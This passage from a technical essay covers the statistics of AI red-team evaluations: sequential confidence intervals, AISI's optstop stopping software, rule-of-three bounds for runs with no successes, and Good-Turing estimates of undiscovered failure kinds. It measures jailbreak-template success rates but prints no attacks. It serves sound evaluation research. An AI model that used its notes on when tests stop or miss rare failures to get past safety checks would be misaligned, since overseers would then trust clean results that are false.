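Here ln is the natural logarithm, w is the variance of one score, and h is a number the team chooses before the run. The interval is most efficient when n is about eight times h. The 400 is 1/0.05², where 0.05 is the 5% error rate.

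Setting w to 1/4, the largest variance such a score can have, makes the guarantee exact at every n, but the team would then need about 2,560 templates to reach plus or minus 3 points. If the actual variance is 0.046, using the estimated variance reduces this to 476. The guarantee is then approximate, and the team should not start looking at results until it has a few dozen templates. Betting methods can adapt to a low variance and keep an exact guarantee.

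Even with the estimated variance, the interval at its most efficient point is about 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary one, so reaching the same width takes about 2.4 times as many templates. A clear decision can need far fewer. With h set to 60 and a running rate of 12%, the whole interval would fall below a 20% limit after about 85 templates, or 425 trials.

### What the sequence estimates when the chances change

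In some campaigns, each trial's chance of success depends on what happened before, for example because the attacker learns. Let pᵢ be the chance of success on trial i, given everything up to that point. Each outcome differs from its own pᵢ by an amount that averages zero, however the chances depend on the past. With w set to 1/4, the formula therefore remains valid for

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

which is the average chance over the trials so far. This target can move. If the chance in the invented campaign was 10.9% for the first 900 trials and 22% for the last 100, the target rose from 10.9% to 12.0%. A confidence sequence could contain the target at every look even though the system never had a stable rate.

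The same applies to the earlier example of an attacker who finds a working email after 500 failures and sends it 100 times. The average chance of success, 17%, is correct for those 600 attempts but not for the next one.

Rejecting fixed candidate rates requires the stronger assumption that the chance is the same value, m, on every trial. Some software also reports only the values that every interval so far has contained. This gives a narrower interval if the target is constant, but can exclude the current target if it changes.

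### Why templates should enter whole

In clustered trials, the chance of success also depends on earlier results. A gambler who had seen a template succeed often could make money by betting that its next attempts would succeed more than 12% of the time, even though 12% is the correct rate for the population. If the team enters trials one at a time, the confidence sequence covers the average chance of success for the templates it used.

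To make a claim about the population of templates, the team should complete all the planned attempts with each template and enter its success rate as a single score. If the team draws templates at random from a large population, the expected score of the next template is the population rate, regardless of the earlier scores.

For the invented campaign, entering the 1,000 trials separately gives an interval of about ±3.1 points. Entering the 40 template rates instead gives about ±8.9 points, compared with ±5.8 for an ordinary interval computed once. The ±8.9 interval is the one that applies to new templates.

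Putting dependent trials in random order does not make them independent. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) describes a test of how models read price charts, in which several scores come from the same market episode. Wang points out that sequential tests are valid here because they use one score or one e-value per episode, not because the pairs of charts are shuffled.

The team can wait until whole templates are complete before looking at the results and still interleave trials, which helps to detect drift. It could draw 20 new templates at a time, run the 100 trials (five per template) in random order, and look only after all of them are complete.

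### How optstop decides when to stop

In August 2026, AISI published optstop, the software that *Knowing When to Stop* describes. The software fits a Bayesian model in which every test item has its own success probability and similar items inform each other's estimates. As results arrive, it computes a credible interval, a range that, according to the model, contains the success rate with a stated probability.

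The main rule is to stop when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen threshold. The default example uses 5 points, or plus or minus 2.5. One threshold determines when an item has had enough repetitions, and another determines when a combination of model and task has had enough trials. In one test on three benchmarks, tightening the threshold from 20 points to 5 raised the number of trials from 117 to 608, out of 1,500 planned.

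AISI validated the software on nine combinations, or cells, of three score types and three performance levels. Each cell had around 2,000 trials, with ten repetitions of about 200 items. The software completed every run and recorded where it would have stopped, so the researcher could compare the shortened run with the full one. The pass-or-fail cells used three question benchmarks. The other six cells used one writing benchmark and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose performance the researcher varied by limiting answer length.

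| Cell | Trials saved | 94% interval for full-run minus shortened-run score (% of scale) | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, low | 84% | −1.0 to 2.5 | Undecided |
| Pass or fail, middle | 59% | −2.9 to 0.7 | Undecided |
| Pass or fail, high | 77% | −0.3 to 1.2 | Yes |
| 0–10 rating, low | 75% | −0.2 to 0.2 | Yes |
| 0–10 rating, middle | 57% | −0.2 to 0.3 | Yes |
| 0–10 rating, high | 92% | −1.1 to 0.0 | Undecided |
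| Continuous score, low | 97% | −0.2 to 0.5 | Yes |
| Continuous score, middle | 93% | −0.4 to 0.5 | Yes |
| Continuous score, high | 95% | −0.2 to 0.9 | Yes |

The savings ranged from 57% to 97%. The region of practical equivalence was ±2% of the scale for pass-or-fail and continuous scores, and ±1% for ratings. No cell showed a difference clearly outside its region. *Knowing When to Stop* attributes the two undecided pass-or-fail cells to the small amount of information in each outcome. It attributes the undecided rating cell to the comparison using the average rating, whereas optstop tracks the most common one.

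When a further analysis pooled all nine cells, the average effect of stopping early was 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to 0.003, well inside a region of ±0.02. All nine cells then counted as equivalent.

The pooled result is weaker evidence for attack success rates than it appears. Cells with graded scores have much narrower intervals, so weighting each cell by its precision gives the three pass-or-fail cells only about 5% of the total weight. The pooled conclusion about the undecided cells depends on assuming that they resemble the others, and that assumption is in doubt for a team that scores attacks as successes or failures.

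The savings also depend on how many trials the original plan included. When the researcher drew the same number of trials in random order, without any adaptive rule, the average for pass-or-fail scores was within 1.7 points of the full run. Much of the saving therefore came from accepting a wider interval than 2,000 trials would give. A team that had planned only enough trials for an interval of plus or minus 2.5 points would have saved less.

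### Why optstop's intervals can be too narrow

The comparison with the full run can't reveal errors that both runs share, such as an unrepresentative set of items. In a separate simulation with known population rates, nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time when that rate was between 10% and 90%. The simulation used a fixed number of trials, so early stopping did not cause the shortfall.

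*Knowing When to Stop* attributes the gap to small samples and to the model's indirect estimate of the population mean. However, the software estimates the average success probability of the items it tested, not of the population they represent, so its interval can leave out the uncertainty about which items were chosen. This is probably a simpler explanation for the gap.

The numbers fit this explanation closely. In the simulation, each item had ten attempts and the intraclass correlation was 1/11. With those values, differences between items and chance within items contribute equal variance. An interval that counts only chance within items is too narrow by a factor of √2, so a nominal 94% interval would contain the population rate 82% of the time. Its average width over the simulated conditions would be 7.1 points, close to the reported 7.0. If this is the cause, testing more items in the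 same way would not close the gap between nominal and actual coverage.

The effect would be larger for the invented campaign. After about 560 trials, an interval of this kind would narrow to plus or minus 2.5 points, while the 97% interval for the population of templates would still be plus or minus 6.6 points. *Knowing When to Stop* also acknowledges that correlated repetitions of an item can inflate the effective sample size.

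The method assumes that the order of the trials carries no information, so drift would invalidate it too. The researcher replayed each cell's results in 15 random orders. The early interval contained the full-run score in all 90 replays of pass-or-fail and continuous scores. However, the order affected the savings, which for the 0–10 ratings rose from 57–92% in the original order to at least 95% in the shuffled ones.

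### When the interval stops narrowing

Optstop has a fallback rule for runs that never reach the target width. It fits a straight line to recent interval widths (the last 15 by default) and stops when the slope is close to zero, unless the narrowing seems to be speeding up. This is a plateau rule applied to the interval width instead of the running average.

To test the plateau rule, the researcher made the slope threshold 100 times looser than the default and used artificial data with success rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. All nine runs stopped under the rule and saved 75% to 81% of the trials, whether the target width was 5 points, 1 point or half a point. The rule therefore can't show that an estimate is precise enough, because it stops at about the same place whatever precision the evaluator asked for.

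The interval's width flattens for the same reason as the running average, because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. At a success rate of 50%, with a check every ten trials, the slope would fall below the loosened threshold after about 490 trials, when the 97% interval would still be about 10 points wide. Checking every five trials would end the run sooner, after about 310, because the width would shrink less between checks.

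With the default threshold, the same calculation gives more than 10,000 trials, which is consistent with the finding that the plateau rule would not have stopped any of the nine validation cells. The rule's behaviour at the default settings remains untested.

A plateau can also mean that the team is collecting the wrong data, such as more attempts with the same 40 templates. Arviv and colleagues found a similar limit on a leaderboard of models that handle images and text. Going from 8,000 to 14,400 examples should have narrowed the interval by about 25% if every example had counted equally, but it narrowed only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. The overall score gave each dataset the same weight, so small datasets with variable results accounted for much of the uncertainty. The researchers recommend enlarging those datasets.

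Their own plateau rule used 44% fewer examples and lost only 0.13 points of precision. The rule is a reasonable way to save money, but the team should report the interval width it reached and check it against the width it needs.

### The Bayesian argument that stopping rules do not matter

Many Bayesian statisticians deny that looking at the results changes what they mean. Suppose an attack succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts, and the team wants to know whether its success rate is below 50%. If the team planned 12 attempts, the one-sided p-value is 7.3%. If it planned to stop at the third success, the p-value is 3.3%, so the same 12 outcomes are significant at the 5% level only under the second plan.

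A Bayesian calculation gives the same answer under both plans. If the rate is p, that particular series of outcomes has probability p³(1 − p)⁹ under either plan. With a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, the probability that the rate is below 50% is therefore 95.4% in both cases. *Knowing When to Stop* uses this argument, known as the Stopping Rule Principle, to justify stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

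It also notes that the principle does not fully cover its own software, optstop. The principle requires a prior that does not depend on the data, but optstop adjusts its prior for each item to the results so far. The principle does apply to optstop's model for the whole task, which has a fixed prior.

Frequentist statisticians reply that a safety test should have a known error rate whatever the tested system's true failure rate. With plenty of data and a nearly flat prior, 95% credible intervals behave much like ordinary confidence intervals, so if an evaluator checks the interval twenty times as results arrive, it will exclude the true failure rate at least once in about a quarter of runs. A developer whose system has a failure rate just above a release limit could keep testing until an interval fell below the limit.

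Bayesians can answer that their probabilities are correct on average if true rates vary as the prior assumes. Among reports that give a 95% probability that a rate is below the limit, 95% will then be right, however the teams decided to stop. But this average includes many systems far from the limit, for which mistakes are rare. A regulator who worries about a developer with a borderline system needs protection against mistakes on that system, which planned looks or a confidence sequence can provide.

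The two approaches agree on some tests. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. If one hypothesis is a single fixed rate, the Bayes factor against it is also an e-value. A team that stops when this factor reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting that rate, however often it checks the results.

Neither side's argument protects against a wrong model. If the model leaves out differences between templates, its interval will be too narrow under any stopping rule.

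### Sequential methods for benchmarks and leaderboards

Several research groups adapted sequential methods to AI benchmarks in 2026. Arviv and colleagues checked results at planned points, with Pocock's correction, and tested this method on 206 models. It used 20% of the examples when they stopped at a confidence interval of plus or minus 2.5 points, about 30% at plus or minus 2 points, and about half at plus or minus 1.5 points.

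They also compared 1,000 pairs of models drawn from the top 50. Their method told the models apart in 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. When the models differed by more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the examples. For differences below 1.2 points, it typically needed the full benchmark.

The method assumes that observations are independent, that their averages are approximately normally distributed, and that the number of looks is fixed in advance. Arviv and colleagues did not correct for comparing many pairs, so the 5% error rate applies to each pair separately.

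Khosravi and Huo correct for both the repeated looks and the number of models. Their method gives each model a set of possible ranks. With 95% probability, every model's set contains its true rank at every look. For each pair of models, an imaginary gambler bets that one scores higher than the other. The method rules out a ranking when the average capital of the bets against it reaches 20. In the simulation where ordinary methods made errors in 30% to 51% of runs, this method made errors in 1.6%.

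Stopping early reduces the amount of evaluation most when the question is narrow. Deciding which of 395 models belonged in the top three on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models scored far from the top-three cutoff and their evaluations could stop early. When only the 20 highest-scoring models were included, it took 31%. Ranking the models fully was slower. Halfway through MMLU, the method had settled half of the 190 pairwise comparisons among those 20 models, and on another benchmark, ARC-Challenge, it had settled almost none.

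At some sample sizes, the extra protection barely reduces the number of comparisons the method can settle. At a planned look halfway through a run, the method settled at least as many comparisons as the strongest fixed-sample method on five of six benchmarks. Earlier in a run, the fixed-sample methods settled more.

Hsu and Shekhar studied whether an evaluator can reach a narrow interval sooner by choosing which questions to ask. They used older models' results to predict which questions would be most informative about a new one. Their confidence sequence remains valid even when these predictions are poor, but it can narrow more slowly. In experiments on artificial data, no selection method was best in every case, and uniform random selection was often competitive. One reason is that a method that rarely selects some questions has to make smaller bets to remain valid.

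These methods make different assumptions about independence. Hsu and Shekhar assume that outcomes on different questions are independent. Khosravi and Huo allow any correlation between models' scores on the same question. If the claim is only about the benchmark itself, they also allow related questions, provided the evaluator draws a random order before the run and uses it for every model. The random order is enough in this case because the questions already asked and those still to come belong to the same fixed set.

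When the claim is about new questions, Khosravi and Huo assume that the items are independent draws from a population. A benchmark with many questions about each passage violates this assumption, as does a campaign with 25 attempts per template. The evaluator can still use the method by drawing whole passages or templates at random and entering one average score for each. The savings will be smaller than those published, because the run has far fewer independent scores.

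## Rates at or near zero

If none of the invented campaign's 1,000 attempts had succeeded, the running average would have been 0% throughout and would have passed every check described so far. The average would not move within any window, all the blocks would match, and the two halves would count as equivalent within any margin. The usual, clustered and batch-means standard errors would all be zero, as they are after any unbroken run of failures.

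Seeing no successes in 1,000 attempts is weaker evidence than it looks. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, there would be a 37% chance that all 1,000 failed. Attackers who made a million attempts against the same system would succeed about 1,000 times. The team therefore needs to know how high the success rate could be before a run with no successes would be surprising.

### The rule of three

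If trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 1,000 failures, the bound is 0.3%. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives almost the same answer unless n is small. For ten failures, it gives 26% instead of 30%.

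The 3/n bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% error at the upper end, so its upper limit is about 3.7/n. The method is much the same with a few successes. The 3 becomes 4.7 with one success and 6.3 with two, so a single success in 1,000 trials would raise the bound from 0.30% to 0.47%.

The team has to set the number of trials beforehand. A team that wants to show that the rate is below 1% might plan 299 trials, patch the system after any success and start counting again. That is reasonable if the patches work. If the patches do nothing, a system with a 1% success rate will still eventually produce 299 failures in a row, after about 1,900 trials on average. The team should therefore report every restart.

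### What 0 in 1,000 supports

The clean campaign had 1,000 attempts but only 40 templates, and the bound depends on which of these the claim treats as the sample:

| Claim | 95% upper bound | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per attempt with these 40 templates | 0.3% | Attempts with the same template are independent |
| Share of similar templates that would succeed at least once in 25 attempts | 7.2% | The 40 templates are a random sample |
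| Success rate per attempt with similar templates | 7.2% | The 40 templates are a random sample |

The first bound holds even if some templates are stronger than others. For a given average success rate, a run with no successes is less likely when the rates differ between templates, so the true bound can only be lower.

The second bound comes from counting each template as one trial, with 0 successes in 40. It applies to the any-of-25 rate, which is the chance that a template succeeds at least once in 25 attempts. The third bound is the same number because a template's success rate per attempt can't be higher than that chance.

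A bound of 7.2% is reasonable even after 1,000 failures. Suppose 7% of the templates in a population always work and the rest never do, so the success rate per attempt is 7%. A team that draws 40 templates at random will miss all the working ones about 5% of the time, and will then see only failures, however many attempts it makes with each template.

Real templates are probably less extreme. Assuming an intraclass correlation of 0.3 lowers the third bound to 1.2% under the beta-binomial model, or to 2.3% if a few templates share one success rate and the rest never work. The team can't use the clean run to choose between these figures or to estimate the correlation, because there is no variance to divide between and within templates. It has to get that estimate from an earlier campaign in which some attacks worked.

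More templates would help without any such assumption. With 1,000 randomly chosen templates and one attempt each, observing no events would put an upper bound of 0.3% on the population rate.

### How informative a clean result can be

A team can use the same calculation to plan a test. Kaur uses the term "false-certification probability" for the chance that a harmful system produces a clean result. If 1% of prompts would draw a harmful response, a test needs 299 prompts to keep this probability below 5%. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Seven of the eight evaluation suites Kaur reviewed have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100.

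Kaur also measures how far a clean result should change somebody's mind. The calculation compares a higher harm rate, p, with an acceptable one, rp, where r is a fraction such as 0.5. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

((1 − p) / (1 − rp))^n

The new odds in favour of the higher rate are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the result favours neither rate.

On a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench, a result with no harmful responses is 0.07 times as likely with a harm rate of 1% as with a rate of 0.5%. An evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 7%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%.

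For a benchmark of at most N prompts to reduce the odds to a fraction τ of their earlier value, the higher rate has to be at least about

−ln(τ) / (N × (1 − r))

When N is 100,000 and τ and r are both 0.5, this rate is 0.0014%, or one harmful response in 72,000. Below that rate, no clean benchmark of feasible size can even halve the odds, and Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence.

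This boundary depends on an assumed budget of 100,000 prompts and on a demanding comparison, with a system that has half the harm rate. Against a harmless system, the boundary would be half as high. If 100,000 independent prompts produced no harmful responses, that would still put an upper bound of 0.003% on the harm rate, which may be low enough for some decisions.

In Kaur's comparison of a 1% harm rate with a lower one, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful response. This is easy to misread, because both results favour the lower rate. Testers would expect about five harmful responses at the 1% rate and between two and three at the lower rate, so even one is fewer than expected. A harmful response that testers can reproduce also proves that the system is capable of that harm, which no number of clean trials can rule out.

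### Independence, clustering and coverage

Kaur's results assume approximately independent trials. If a red-teamer adapts each prompt to the previous response, a whole campaign of a hundred prompts counts as one trial.

A single campaign can still be informative. Suppose, for illustration, that it would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If it fails, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. To measure the 90% figure, the team has to run the same kind of campaign against a system known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report such a figure.

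For prompts that come from shared templates, Kaur uses the design effect as a first approximation. Clustering makes a clean run more likely at any given harm rate, so a test needs more prompts. But Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula for the bound, and recommends a model such as the beta-binomial instead. In the clean campaign, an effective sample size of 122 would give a bound of 2.4%, twice the bound from the beta-binomial.

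Kaur's example of unclear reporting is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. This per-response rate matters more to users, because they receive individual responses. In nine safety disclosures from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials, and none with information about clustering.

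A result of zero also applies only to the kinds of prompts in the test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of one open-weight model with the same 75 prompts in six languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English, but between five and eight in each of the other languages. If the prompts are independent, the English result gives an upper bound of 3.9%, while the observed rates in the other languages ranged from 6.7% to 10.7%. Adding more English prompts would not have revealed these higher rates. The individual rates are uncertain because software translated the prompts and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results.

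### Optstop's safeguard for low rates

Software that stops when an interval becomes narrow enough can end a run before a rare success appears, because intervals are narrowest near 0% and 100%. To guard against this, AISI's optstop multiplies the interval's width by 5 before comparing it with the stopping threshold when estimated performance is below 1%. With a threshold of 5 points, the real interval must therefore be narrower than 1 point. Below 1%, optstop also makes its plateau rule five times stricter.

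*Knowing When to Stop* tests the safeguard in an appendix, using artificial pass-or-fail data with 200 items and ten attempts at each. The lowest success rate tested was nominally 1% but actually 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the software stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the true value. With the safeguard's factor set to 5, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. With factors of 10 and 50, it used 1,590 to 1,920 of the 2,000 trials and was only slightly more accurate.

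In this test, the safeguard switched on when the estimated rate was below 10%, whereas the default threshold is 1%. The estimate after 120 trials was 2.7%, so with the default threshold the safeguard would probably have stayed off and the run would have ended there, with the same error. An evaluator who expects a rate near 1% should therefore raise the threshold or set a minimum number of trials.

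A larger factor doesn't always make the software run more trials. At the lowest success rate, the number of trials rose steadily with the factor in only two of five simulated datasets. With large factors, the interval may never become narrow enough, so the less predictable plateau rule ends the run instead.

The safeguard works only for rates near zero. If a team counts each refusal as a success, the rate will be near 100% and the software will not apply the safeguard. When attacks rarely succeed, the team should count each successful attack as a success instead.

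### A settled rate and an unfinished search

A success rate can be constant while testers keep finding new ways for the system to fail. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, using records of real coding-agent sessions. A language model identified the failures, and the researchers grouped them into 538 kinds. They simulated testing by drawing sessions at random from a fixed set, so the overall failure rate never changed. The chance that the next session would show a new kind of failure started at about 15% and fell only slowly to below 10%.

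The Good-Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates this chance from the kinds seen exactly once:

chance that the next trial shows a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of trials

*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) derives the estimate by leaving out one trial at a time and checking whether its kind appears among the others. The kind will be missing only if it appeared once in the full set, so the estimate is the share of trials whose kind appeared exactly once.

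If the 120 successes in the original campaign fall into 15 kinds, nine kinds might account for 114 of them, with the other six kinds appearing once each. The estimated chance that the next trial produces a new kind is then 6/1,000, or 0.6%, so the team could expect a new kind about once every 167 trials. The attack success rate could stay at 12% while new kinds kept appearing.

The estimate is uncertain when there are few trials. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound for independent draws. With 1,000 trials and 95% confidence, the true chance is within about 16 percentage points of the estimate. The typical error is much smaller, but a bound this wide is useless for a chance of 0.6%.

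The estimate also shares a flaw with the usual standard error, because it is zero when no kind appeared exactly once. If there were no successes, the team can use the rule of three, since the first success would be a new kind. If there were some successes, the team can plan a final block of trials and count the new kinds in it. When trials are independent draws from a fixed population, the chance of a new kind cannot rise as the list of known kinds grows. A final block of 300 trials with no new kinds therefore puts an upper bound of 1% on that chance.

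Li and colleagues provide a bound that a team can check after every session. As with a confidence sequence, an imaginary gambler bets that the chance of seeing a new kind has fallen below a given level. The method spreads the gambler's money over many starting times, because bets made early, when new kinds are still common, would lose most of it. The bound stayed above the true chance throughout in 97.3% of 1,000 simulated runs of up to 3,000 sessions. It was tighter than two bounds based on Good-Turing, including one that is valid for only a single look. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance was below 10%.

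All these figures depend on what counts as a new kind of failure. If the team treats every failure as unique, the chance of finding a new kind never falls below the failure rate. If it uses a few broad categories, the search will soon look complete. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it, which ties the definition to the developer's decision. Their bound also does not account for severity, so a very unlikely but catastrophic failure could remain undiscovered.

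### Lessons from software fuzzing

Software testers use the same estimate in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find faults. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, tested an image-processing library this way and counted the different paths that the inputs took through its code:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
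| Crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The crash rate was zero throughout, but the search was much closer to completion after 24 hours than after 12. Judging by the time since the last discovery would have led to the opposite conclusion. That time depends on a single event, and Böhme found that estimates based on it could change by four orders of magnitude within seconds.

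A program's first crash would also be a new path, so the chance of a first crash is at most the chance of a new path. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that testers who have seen no errors can use the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new path as an upper bound on the chance of an error. A red team with no successes could similarly sort all its responses into kinds, such as plain refusals, partial answers and unusual tool calls. If 12 kinds appeared exactly once in 1,000 trials, the estimated chance of a new kind of response, harmful or not, would be 1.2%. This is looser than the rule of three's 0.3%, but it also estimates how much of the system's behaviour the team has yet to see.

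### When testers adapt

Good-Turing assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the same population. Fuzzers often break this assumption by building new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. In Böhme's test, the inputs had covered 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes, and a related method predicted that coverage would be 71.7% after 15 minutes. It was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had found inputs that reached new code and built more inputs from them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this problem adaptive bias, since the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign.

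Human red-teamers do the same when they develop a promising attack. They can also lower the estimate by accident. If the team in the example repeats each of its six one-off successes to confirm it, every kind will have appeared at least twice and the estimate will drop from 0.6% to zero. The team has learned nothing about undiscovered kinds, so it should leave such repeats out of the count.

Repeated attempts with the same template have a similar effect, because a kind that only one template can trigger may still appear many times. For a claim about new templates, the team should divide the number of kinds that appeared with exactly one template by the number of templates. If 12 of the 15 kinds each came from a single template, the estimate is 12/40, or 0.3 new kinds from the next template's 25 attempts. The trial-by-trial estimate of 0.6% would give only half that number.

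Li and colleagues allow the choice of tasks to depend on earlier results, but only if the team knows the ratio between how often it chooses each task and how often users would, and that ratio has a fixed limit. A program that picks from a list of task categories can meet this condition, but a person following a hunch can't. A team that wants both discoveries and a valid estimate should therefore run a random sample of tasks alongside the open-ended search and calculate the estimate from that sample alone.
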